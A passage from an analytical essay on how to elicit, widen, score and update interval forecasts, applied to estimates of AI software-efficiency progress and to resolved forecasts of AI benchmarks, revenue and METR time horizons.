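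Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues developed a four-step question in 2010. It asks for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and the person's confidence that the range contains the truth. The analyst then widens or narrows every range to the same confidence level. In three small studies, each with 21 to 34 experts, epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists predicted disease rates or the size of marine animal populations. After adjustment to 80%, their intervals contained the truth about 68% of the time. The method suits what Teigen and Jørgensen found because it lets people choose a range that seems natural and then say how little they trust it.

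Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divided the possible answers into bins and asked people to give each bin a probability, totaling 100%. Intervals calculated from these probabilities had higher hit rates than intervals the same people gave directly. Part of the gain may come from information in the bins. Yaniv and Foster saw something similar with their ready-made scales, where the hit rate was 55% overall but 46% without the answers that covered the whole scale. For software progress, bins that end at "above 20×" would suggest a different answer from bins that end at "above 500×". Later experiments on sports results and other people's preferences found that spreading probabilities over the outcomes usually made people more confident in their predictions. Bins are therefore useful for checking a range, but less reliable for correcting overconfidence.

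Asking people why they might be wrong lowers their confidence, but most of the evidence comes from questions with two possible answers, and it doesn't show how much wider an interval becomes. The reasons also have to be specific enough for a forecaster to calculate with. "The studies could be wrong" is too vague, but "all the studies took their compute figures from one database" points to an error that would move every estimate together.

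Feedback reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. After Alpert and Raiffa showed students their first results, the share of 50% intervals that contained the truth rose from 34% to 44%, and the share of 98% intervals that missed it fell from 34% to 19%, still almost ten times the intended 2%.

### The four-step question applied to software progress

Suppose a forecaster wants an 80% interval for software progress at today's frontier, including post-training. The numbers below are one person's possible answers.

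1. *Lowest realistic value.* The forecaster looks only for evidence of slow progress. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues gave 2.1× a year without better data or post-training, and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gave 2× to 5×. The answer is 2×.
2. *Highest realistic value.* Now the forecaster looks only for evidence of fast progress. One regression by Ho and colleagues gave 20×, as did Scher's final estimate for catch-up progress, which should be faster than progress at the frontier. The answer is 20×.
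3. *Best guess.* The main estimate by Ho and colleagues was 6×, and the forecaster sees no strong reason to move from it.
4. *Confidence.* That estimate rests on three model families, developers rarely disclose their post-training compute, and laboratories with more compute may also have better software. The forecaster puts only 65% on the range from 2× to 20×.

The forecaster then converts the 65% range to an 80% range. On a bell curve, the middle 65% extends 0.93 standard deviations from the centre and the middle 80% extends 1.28, so each side must be 1.37 times as long on a log scale. The lower end of the 65% range is a factor of 3 below the best guess. The lower end of the 80% range is therefore a factor of 3^1.37 ≈ 4.5 below it, at 1.3×. The upper end of the 65% range is a factor of 3.3 above the best guess, and the same calculation moves it to about 31×.

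The forecaster now checks each end separately. A 10% chance that the rate is below 1.3× seems too high. At that rate, software would have improved less than fourfold in five years, which is hard to reconcile with how much better gpt-oss-20b is than GPT-3 on similar compute. The forecaster therefore raises the lower end to 1.6×. A 10% chance of a rate above 31× seems about right.

Experts who answered the four-step question had a hit rate of only 68% even after this conversion, so the interval needs one more correction. Raising the hit rate to 80% would mean stretching each side by another 1.29 times, which gives 1.1× to 50×. At the lower end, the forecaster has direct evidence from real models and a floor of 1×, so moving to 1.5× may be enough. At the upper end, the full correction is easier to justify because comparisons over many years are weak evidence about progress since reasoning models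 arrived. The forecaster's best guess is then 6× a year, with an 80% interval of 1.5× to 50×. This interval spans a factor of 33, compared with 10 for the first answers to steps 1 and 2.

### Does practice on trivia carry over?

Many calibration courses use questions with known answers. *Does "calibrated probability assessment" training work?* describes training run by the consultant Douglas Hubbard, in which students give 90% intervals for facts such as the air distance from Los Angeles to New York. Hubbard reports that this practice makes people better at estimating other things, including future events.

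Part of the skill plausibly transfers from trivia practice. Someone who finds that their "90%" intervals contain the truth half the time learns how sure they should feel when they say 90%, and that lesson doesn't depend on the subject. In a forecasting tournament on politics and economics, less than an hour of training in probability and reasoning improved accuracy by roughly 6% to 11%. But that training didn't involve trivia practice, and the tournament scored the probabilities of events rather than the widths of intervals.

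The people with the best records practise on the thing they forecast. Weather forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities of rain and ranges for temperature, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to large numbers of similar forecasts and rapid feedback. Forecasters of software progress get no such feedback, and practising on trivia questions misleads them about where errors come from. A person who misjudges the distance to New York has forgotten or never knew a fact, whereas a forecaster of software progress may know every study and inherit a bias shared by all of them.

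Forecasters can get more relevant practice by writing down an 80% interval for a new study's central estimate before opening the study. They can also study the published values of a physical constant up to some year, give an interval for the modern value, and see how far off a whole field's error bars can be. This teaches something about shared bias, but a good score wouldn't prove that the same person's interval for software progress is wide enough.

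Language models also tend to give intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Elliot Epstein, John Winnicki and colleagues gave several models estimation questions whose answers can vary by orders of magnitude. The models' 99% intervals contained the truth only 65% of the time on average. The researchers could correct this by measuring the errors on questions with known answers and widening the other intervals to match. That correction works when the new questions resemble the old ones, but no set of solved questions resembles the question of how fast AI software is progressing. Newer models need to be tested again because they may need a different correction.

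### Intervals that are too wide

This evidence might suggest that forecasters should widen their intervals. The next table does this for Ho's range of 2× to 50×. Each row assumes that his 80% intervals contain the truth as often as those of one of the groups above.

| Assumed hit rate | Stretch on a log scale | Ho's range would become |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (well calibrated) | None | 2× to 50× |
| 68% (four-step question) | 1.3 times | 1.3× to 80× |
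| 57% (separate bounds) | 1.6 times | 0.7× to 140× |
| 39% (single range) | 2.5 times | 0.2× to 570× |

The last two rows have lower ends below 1×, which is hardly believable. Ho had also seen how widely the published error bars ranged before he chose his interval, so he may have already widened it in a way that students in an experiment do not. Alpert and Raiffa warned against telling everyone to widen their intervals, because the size of the error varied so much between people and questions.

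McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which professional auditors' 50% and 80% intervals for account balances were too wide. Their 98% intervals were slightly too narrow and contained the truth 93% of the time. The auditors had received detailed training in probability and could revise their answers, so the result may be due more to this training than to their profession.

An interval that is too wide also distorts later calculations. If Ho's range is right and someone widens it to 0.7× to 140×, the fitted chance of a rate above 50× rises from 10% to about 21%, and the mean rises from 22× to about 80×. Anyone who plans around that higher mean will expect much faster progress than Ho does, even though the wider range looks more cautious.

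## How have interval forecasts of AI progress fared?

Nobody can directly score an interval for software progress. The nearest substitutes are interval forecasts of AI benchmark scores and company revenue, which can be checked against later measurements. These forecasts are a closer test than almanac questions because the forecasters know the field and face the same kinds of surprise.

### A forecast that nobody has settled

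In December 2025, Scher used his estimate for MIRI to make a testable prediction. His baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. He predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least compute used to train any model scoring 65 would be around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. This applies his estimate of 20× a year, with its range of 2× to 200×, to a single model. The commenter who had criticised his method predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴, which implies a fall of about 13×, with a range of 3.8× to 63×.

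The date has passed, and neither of them appears to have published a result. One obstacle is that the index changed in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis replaced three of its ten tests with harder ones. The top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the best model with public weights scored 42 on the new version. Scher's reference model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, also has public weights, so it scored at most 42, more than 20 points short of 65.

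In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three more tests, removed one and changed the weights. On 6 August the highest score it reported was 63, so no model had yet reached 65 at any price. Another version followed on 4 September, less than four weeks before the forecast fell due. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. To settle the forecast as Scher meant it, someone would have to run the 2025 tests on 2026 models.

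Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, is a different scale but allows a rough answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 145.0 on it, and so does Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in April 2026 and which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. An earlier Alibaba model of the same kind took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by Scher's calculation. If the new one took about as much, the compute needed to reach that score had fallen at least 4.9× by the due date. That is slower than either best guess but inside both intervals, and the fall would be larger if another model had reached the score with less compute by then.

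Even this is uncertain because some compute data are missing. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini scored 145.9 in August 2025, before DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute. If small closed models like this one needed less compute to train than any open model, the true record could be far below 7.8 × 10²³. Scher had excluded models without a reasonably confident compute estimate from his analysis, but he did not say in his forecast whether the same rule would apply to the outcome.

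### Scoring an interval

Counting hits would not separate the two forecasts if both intervals contained the answer, and it would reward anyone who gave an absurdly wide range. The interval score charges for width as well. For an 80% interval from l to u, it is

score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the truth falls outside)

and lower is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, which here is 2/0.2 = 10. It makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster moves the lower end down by a small step, the score rises by one step for certain and falls by ten steps if the truth is below the interval. The move pays only if the chance of that is above 10%, so the forecaster does best by stopping at the 10th percentile. The same reasoning puts the upper end at the 90th.

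For quantities like compute, the distances should be measured in log points. Scher's interval spans a factor of 100, or 4.6 log points, and the commenter's spans a factor of about 17, or 2.8 log points.

| Least compute for a score of 65 | Scher's score | Commenter's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP (inside both) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 × 10²² FLOP (inside Scher's only) | 4.6 | 2.8 + 10 × 0.69 = 9.7 |

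The commenter's interval is narrower, which improves its score by 1.8 points, but missing the answer by 0.18 log points, or a factor of 1.2, cancels that advantage. The narrower interval therefore scores better if the answer is between about 5 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose Scher's beliefs were log-normal and exactly right. The commenter's interval would contain the answer only 56% of the time, but it would score better than Scher's on about 62% of such questions. Scher would still have the better expected score (6.3 against 7.4, where lower is better), because the commenter would lose less often but by much more. On a single question, the overconfident forecaster would therefore probably score better.

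### The 2025 survey

The largest set of resolved intervals about AI comes from a survey run over the winter of 2024–25 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) counts 421 respondents. Most claimed some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025, and between 111 and 149 of them gave valid 80% intervals on each question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

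| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
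| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The average hit rate is 77%, far above the 39% to 57% found in the laboratory experiments with 80% intervals. It may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing, and the hit rate may have been calculated before that correction. People who fill in optional intervals may also be more careful than those who don't.

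The median forecast could be wrong while most individual intervals still contained the result. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median was 7 points too high, but 87% of the intervals contained the actual score. On FrontierMath, the median was almost perfect, yet nearly a quarter of the intervals missed. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high. Pooling the two groups cancelled these errors in the median but did not change which individual intervals missed.

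The median revenue forecast was too low, and many of the intervals missed the actual figure. Forecasters started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Like Millikan's faulty viscosity value, this one wrong input pushed everyone's answer in the same direction. If forecasters simply multiplied it by an expected growth factor, it explains about half of the miss on a log scale. Revenue then grew 4.8×, when many had expected 2× to 3×.

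The revenue question is also the most similar to software progress. Revenue and software efficiency both multiply from year to year with no obvious upper limit, whereas a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. One question is weak evidence, but it would be risky to assume that the 87% for SWE-Bench Verified, rather than the 58% for revenue, applies to an estimate like Ho's.

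### Cases where progress was slower

The AI Futures Project, a research group, also overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified. Its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research within a few years, had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Three of the group's staff did well in the survey overall, with one placing tenth of 413. But on the questions where each did worst against other forecasters, all three had expected faster progress than occurred, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

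Epoch AI's review of the survey gives another example. In May 2025, its writer expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by December and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The writer blames this overestimate partly on reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same kind of error. Cotra later wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that the revenue forecast of $17 billion had been much too low. Cotra had also multiplied the outdated starting figure. Applying the same growth factor to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, still too low but by much less.

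### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's new forecasts, from January 2026, include a METR time horizon of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. That range is a 60% interval, and such intervals should miss the actual value four times in ten. A log-normal fitted to these numbers has an 80% interval of roughly 12 to 52 hours.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. In March, less than two months after publishing the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative, and guessed in Planned Obsolescence that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it. That outcome had about a 1% chance under the distribution fitted to the January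 forecast, so Cotra was now rejecting the interval as well as the median.

The latest measurements fit the January interval better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's median was too low by a factor of 1.7, but the outcome was at the 80th percentile of the forecast. Six more weeks at that pace would bring the figure to just over 50 hours, which is outside the 60% interval, at about the top of the 80% interval, and only half of the March guess.

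Like Cotra's median, METR staff had underestimated the time horizon, even though they work closest to the measurement. In an informal poll, they gave an average probability of only 29% to a time horizon above 32 hours by the end of 2026.

Even in January, though, nobody can be sure whether the interval contained the outcome, because the outcome will itself be an uncertain estimate. When ErnestScribbler counted people's failed attempts at METR's tasks as well as their successful ones, the time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. That would raise a 40-hour horizon to between 51 and 59 hours. Cotra's prediction of 169 on Epoch AI's index is easier to check and looks close to on track. The top score was 154 in January, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June.

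Cotra also named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August, with help from two AI models, Cotra reviewed all ten for Planned Obsolescence. AI had managed two of the easier five, playing through a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. A coherent four-minute video looked likely by December, and the evidence on organising a child's birthday party was unclear. AI had managed only one of the harder five, producing publishable mathematics, and only "in spirit", because it still explained its proofs badly. Organising a wedding, another of the harder tasks, was still far beyond it.

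Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast, though the number of successes is less striking. If the forecast probabilities were correct, about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be expected to succeed by December, and by August roughly three and one had. Even five successes among the easier tasks would not be very surprising, since five independent events that each have an 80% chance all happen about a third of the time. Cotra adds that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so faster progress on this list may not mean faster progress in general.

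### Tournaments and expert panels

Forecasters with less of a stake in AI have mostly expected too little progress. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters had given probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the results that AI reached on three language benchmarks, while the specialists had given 21%, 25% and 44%. For AI's gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%.

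The four questions were not independent, because the answers all depended on how fast language models improved. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities as if they were independent gives a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000, but if the pace of improvement had settled all four questions together, it could have been as high as 2.3%. The record still counts against the superforecasters, but as something closer to one bad miss than four.

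The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So they did not consistently underestimate technology, and adjusting all their forecasts towards faster progress would have made some of them worse. Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

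The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the total variance in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. A standard deviation that covers both is therefore about 1.4 times as large as one that covers only a typical expert's own uncertainty.

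In spring 2026 the panel forecast a stricter version of METR's measure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At a doubling time of four months, the record would pass the experts' median about two weeks later. The medians were almost certainly too low, but the experts' intervals may have been wide enough to include the result.

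### Do the errors run in one direction?

Tournament participants and the standing panel underestimated AI capabilities. People who follow AI closely have both overestimated and underestimated progress on benchmarks, and those who forecast revenue mostly underestimated it. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the research benchmarks as those who expected it later. A forecaster who already believes software progress is fast, as Ho and Scher do, can't justify raising the estimate further by arguing that "people always underestimate AI".

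Early checks also make underestimates easier to find than overestimates, because a record can pass a year-end forecast in May, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until 31 December. Cotra's March revision and the panel's time horizon were both noticed this way. The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey, which closed in January, will give a fairer comparison once the year is over.

### What ten resolved intervals can show

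The table compares two forecasters who each have ten resolved 80% intervals on unrelated questions. One is well calibrated, and the other's intervals contain the truth 57% of the time, which was the hit rate when experimenters asked for each bound separately.

| Hits out of 10 | Chance if the true rate is 80% | Chance if the true rate is 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 27% | 3% |
| 8 | 30% | 9% |
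| 7 | 20% | 19% |
| 6 | 9% | 25% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% |
| 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 22% |

Seven hits are almost no help in telling a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one, because each would get seven about a fifth of the time. Eight hits, the ideal result, favour good calibration by only about three to one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will get seven or fewer about a third of the time. Only extreme results are informative. Five hits, for example, favour overconfidence by about eight to one.

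Intervals on related questions provide even less information about the hit rate. If the hits have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, ten intervals provide about as much as 2.7 independent ones. Several questions in the 2025 survey were probably related, since scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together as models improve.

Adding forecasters doesn't solve this. The survey produced 906 intervals, but they covered only seven outcomes, and one unexpected revenue result caused dozens of them to miss. Treating each question as a single observation gives an average hit rate of 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 87%. These forecasters were therefore probably less overconfident than the students in most experiments, at least on questions like these, but the data can't show whether their 80% intervals would contain the outcome 80% or 70% of the time in the long run.

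Forecasts without stated probabilities can't be checked for calibration. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% rate of full hits would show excellent calibration if the writers had given each prediction a 50% chance, but poor calibration if they had been 80% sure of each.

A forecaster needs about 110 independent intervals to distinguish a true hit rate of 80% from one of 70% with reasonable reliability. At seven questions a year, that would take about sixteen years.

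## How far should the estimate move when a new consideration arrives?

In an Epoch AI post, Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year and an interval of 2× to 50×, but added that the numbers might change depending on "the day and what I had for breakfast that morning". New evidence can give a forecaster reason to move an estimate, and so can rethinking old evidence. But an estimate can also move for no good reason, because judgment is noisy and the same person may give 8× on Monday and 12× on Thursday.

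New reasoning can matter as much as new data. The forecaster who raised an estimate from 4× to 6.3× did so after noticing that existing studies left out innovations that help more at larger scales, not after seeing a new study. But a better argument and a change of mood can feel the same to the forecaster. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post about when AI will reach certain milestones, one reader compared their own dates with those of two other forecasters. The reader soon withdrew the comparison, mostly after thinking more carefully, and admitted, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

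### Asking the same person twice

The economists Wolff and Bauer (2018) model this kind of instability in *Elusive Beliefs*. They suppose that a person has a distribution of possible beliefs, cannot inspect it directly, and draws one at random each time they need a belief. If that is right, Ho's 10× was one draw, and the average of several draws would be a better summary of what he thinks.

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked more than 400 people questions such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses had a smaller squared error than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth of what people would get by averaging with a stranger's guess when the second guess was immediate, and about a third when it came three weeks later. The delay presumably helped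 because people had forgotten their first answer and drew on different knowledge.

Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found a way to get some of this benefit without the wait. In their 2009 experiment, people estimated the dates of historical events. Some then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Averaging their two answers improved accuracy by about 4%, compared with almost nothing for people who simply answered twice.

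These are small gains on trivia questions, and averaging removes only the errors that differ from one occasion to the next. If missing data on post-training makes all of Ho's guesses too high, their average will be too high as well. But repeated estimates are also useful for measuring the noise. Suppose Ho wrote down a fresh estimate every few weeks without reading anything new, and his answers typically varied by a factor of 1.5. If he centred his interval on one of those answers, he would need to widen it only from a factor of 5 on each side to a factor of about 5.4.

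### Weighing one study against an existing estimate

Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence should move the estimate if the forecaster can say how uncertain both the old estimate and the new study are. The calculation is easiest in log10 units, where a factor of ten is 1 and a factor of two is about 0.3.

Suppose a forecaster believes the rate is 3×, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and then reads a study that finds 16×. If both uncertainties are normal on the log scale and independent, the new estimate is

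new = old + w × (study − old), where w = s₀² / (s₀² + s²)

Here s₀ is the standard deviation of the old belief and s is the study's total error, including doubt about its method. The old estimate is log10(3) ≈ 0.48 and the study's result is log10(16) ≈ 1.20, so the gap is 0.73. With s₀ = 0.3 and s = 0.6, the weight on the study is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2. The estimate rises by 0.2 × 0.73 ≈ 0.15, to 0.62, which is about 4.2×.

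| Study's total error | Weight on the study | New estimate | New 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (a factor of 2) | 50% | 6.9× | 3.7× to 13× |
| 0.6 (a factor of 4) | 20% | 4.2× | 1.9× to 9.3× |
| 1.0 (a factor of 10) | 8% | 3.4× | 1.5× to 8.0× |

The study's result is 16× in every row, so disagreements about how far to move the estimate are mostly about s. A forecaster who takes s from the published error bar will usually move it too far.

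The same formula applies to criticism of a study. Suppose the forecaster trusted the study, moved to 6.9×, and then learned of a flaw that could have biased the result in either direction, like the one Whitfill raised in Ho's paper. The flaw should change the estimate as well as widen the interval, because it raises s. If s rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the estimate should go back down to 4.2×. The forecaster has to redo the calculation from the start, which is only possible if they wrote down what they believed before reading the study.

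The formula fails for very surprising results. With an error of 0.6, a study that found 30,000× would move the estimate from 3× to 19×, further than a study that found 16× would. Hardly anyone would accept that, and Ho set aside a figure like that as an outlier. A result six standard deviations from what the forecaster expected is much better evidence that the study's error is larger than 0.6 than that progress is fast, so past some point a more extreme result should move the estimate less.

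### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster usually has several studies to weigh, and the more correlated their errors are, the less they should move the estimate together. Suppose three analyses all find 16×, each with a total error of 0.6. If their errors are independent, the estimate should move from 3× to 6.1×. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it should move to 4.7×. If all three use the same data and share the same faults, they count as one analysis, and the estimate should move only to 4.2×. A forecaster who mistakenly counted ten reports of the same finding as independent evidence would move to 9.9×.

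By November 2026, METR had reported that Anthropic was developing AI much faster than before. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions of forecasters who had then revised their dates for advanced AI. Most of what moved them was the METR report itself, so a reader who saw half a dozen respected people revise their dates in the same fortnight did not have six separate reasons to move. Their reactions are still some evidence about how to read the report.

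Overlap is harder to notice within one person's reasoning. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used three methods to forecast when AI would automate coding, based on METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and he reasonably took this as some reason for more confidence, since the methods use different data. But he had supplied the uncertain inputs to all three by judgment, and the team acknowledged that it might have leaned towards inputs that confirmed its existing views. If so, the dates agree partly because the same views shaped all three forecasts.

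### How much movement an interval allows

A forecaster who expects to hold a higher estimate next month should hold it today. If the only thing missing is the time to read a paper whose conclusion they already know, they can move now. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, today's estimate therefore equals the expected value of tomorrow's. (For software progress, this applies to the mean of the log of the rate, which on a symmetrical log scale is also the log of the median.)

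A rise and a fall in the estimate need not be equally likely. A forecaster whose estimate is 10× might see a 10% chance that a striking new model will double it to 20×, and a 90% chance that no such model appears and it slips to 9.3×. Weighted by probability, these changes roughly cancel on the log scale, so the estimate can drift down for months without the forecaster having made a mistake.

The size of the moves is also constrained. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that the expected sum of squared movements in a belief equals the expected reduction in its variance. They illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, and the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the squared movements add up to 1/16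 + 4/16 = 5/16. If it lands tails, the belief falls to 0% and stays there, so the total is 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected total is 3/16, which equals the initial variance.

The same rule applies to the study that found 16×. Its error is 0.3, so reading it halves the forecaster's variance from 0.09 to 0.045. Before reading it, the forecaster should have expected an average squared movement of 0.045. The actual squared movement, from 3× to 6.9×, was 0.13 because the result was surprising. A less surprising result would have moved the estimate less, and over many studies the average squared movement should match the average reduction in variance.

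An interval of 2× to 50× has a standard deviation of 0.55 in log10, and so a variance of about 0.30. Suppose Ho expected to change his best guess by a factor of two every month for a year. Each move would be about 0.30 in log10, and the squares of the twelve moves would add up to about 1.09. But even learning the true rate exactly could reduce his variance by only 0.30. A forecaster who expects to move this much either has given too narrow an interval or is overreacting to news. An interval centred on 10× would have to run from about 0.5× to 220× to justify such moves. If the 2× to 50× interval is right, the typical monthly move can be at most a factor of 1.44, and less if any uncertainty remains at the end of the year.

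Noise uses up this allowance quickly. If each monthly statement includes a random error of 26%, or 0.1 in log10, the errors alone add about 0.24 to the year's squared movement. That is four-fifths of the 0.30 allowance, and none of it reflects new information. It is better to leave a published estimate alone until the change it seems to need is clearly larger than its usual day-to-day variation.

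Real forecasters tend to move their estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to do so on others. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found about five times as much movement in ordinary people's expectations about their own wages as the reduction in uncertainty could justify.

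People tend to update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. According to the curve they fitted, a clue that should have raised a person's belief from 50% to 51% raised it to about 52%, while a clue that should have raised it to 90% raised it only to about 83%. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at clues that should have raised belief to 64%. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much when the outcome was far off and news meant little, and too little near the end.

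Most news about software progress is weak evidence, such as a cheap model doing well on a benchmark or an executive quoting a number. The experiments suggest that forecasters will overreact to this kind of news and underreact to strong studies.

### How Ho and Scher left 3× behind

Ho's published central estimates rose from 3× in 2024 to 6× in 2025 and 10× in February 2026. The direct move from 3× to 10× is 0.52 in log10 units, which squares to 0.27. Measured against the 2024 study's published error bar, that move looks like almost four standard deviations.

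Much of that shift comes from a change in what is being estimated, because the 2024 study covered only pre-training. Adding the earlier allowance of 2× a year for post-training raises its estimate to 5.4×. The remaining move to 10× is a factor of 1.9, and the square of its base-10 logarithm is 0.07. That would be unremarkable for anyone whose interval was as wide as Ho's is now. He never published an earlier interval for the same quantity, so we can't tell whether he moved by more than he should have expected.

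Scher moved his estimate further, from 3× to 20×, after his own analysis gave 16× or 57×. The square of that move, measured in factors of ten (log10), is 0.68. It would have been 0.32 if he had started from 5.4×.

We can work backwards from Scher's final interval of 2× to 200× to the belief he would have needed at the start. If his new evidence was the 57× figure, moving from 3× to 20× means giving that evidence 64% of the weight. For his old belief to keep the other 36% and still leave him with so wide an interval, its 80% range must have run from about 0.06× to 140×, which is wider than anyone means by "3× a year". If his new evidence was the 16× figure, he moved past it, and no weighted average of 3× and 16× can do that.

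Scher more or less discarded the 3× figure instead of averaging it with his new result. He said he should have known it was wrong, because it came from pre-training alone. Rethinking old evidence like this can justify a bigger revision than any single study could. It also means he had been repeating the 3× figure without checking it. Many people who cite a well-known number probably haven't checked it either, and their first careful look will produce a large revision, up or down.

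### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes a longer series of revisions. They are to forecasts of dates rather than rates, but software progress is one of the main inputs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's writers said that Kokotajlo's median had already moved a year later while the team was working on the scenario. The later forecasts are for different milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is roughly the equivalent for research staff.

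| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the start of 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

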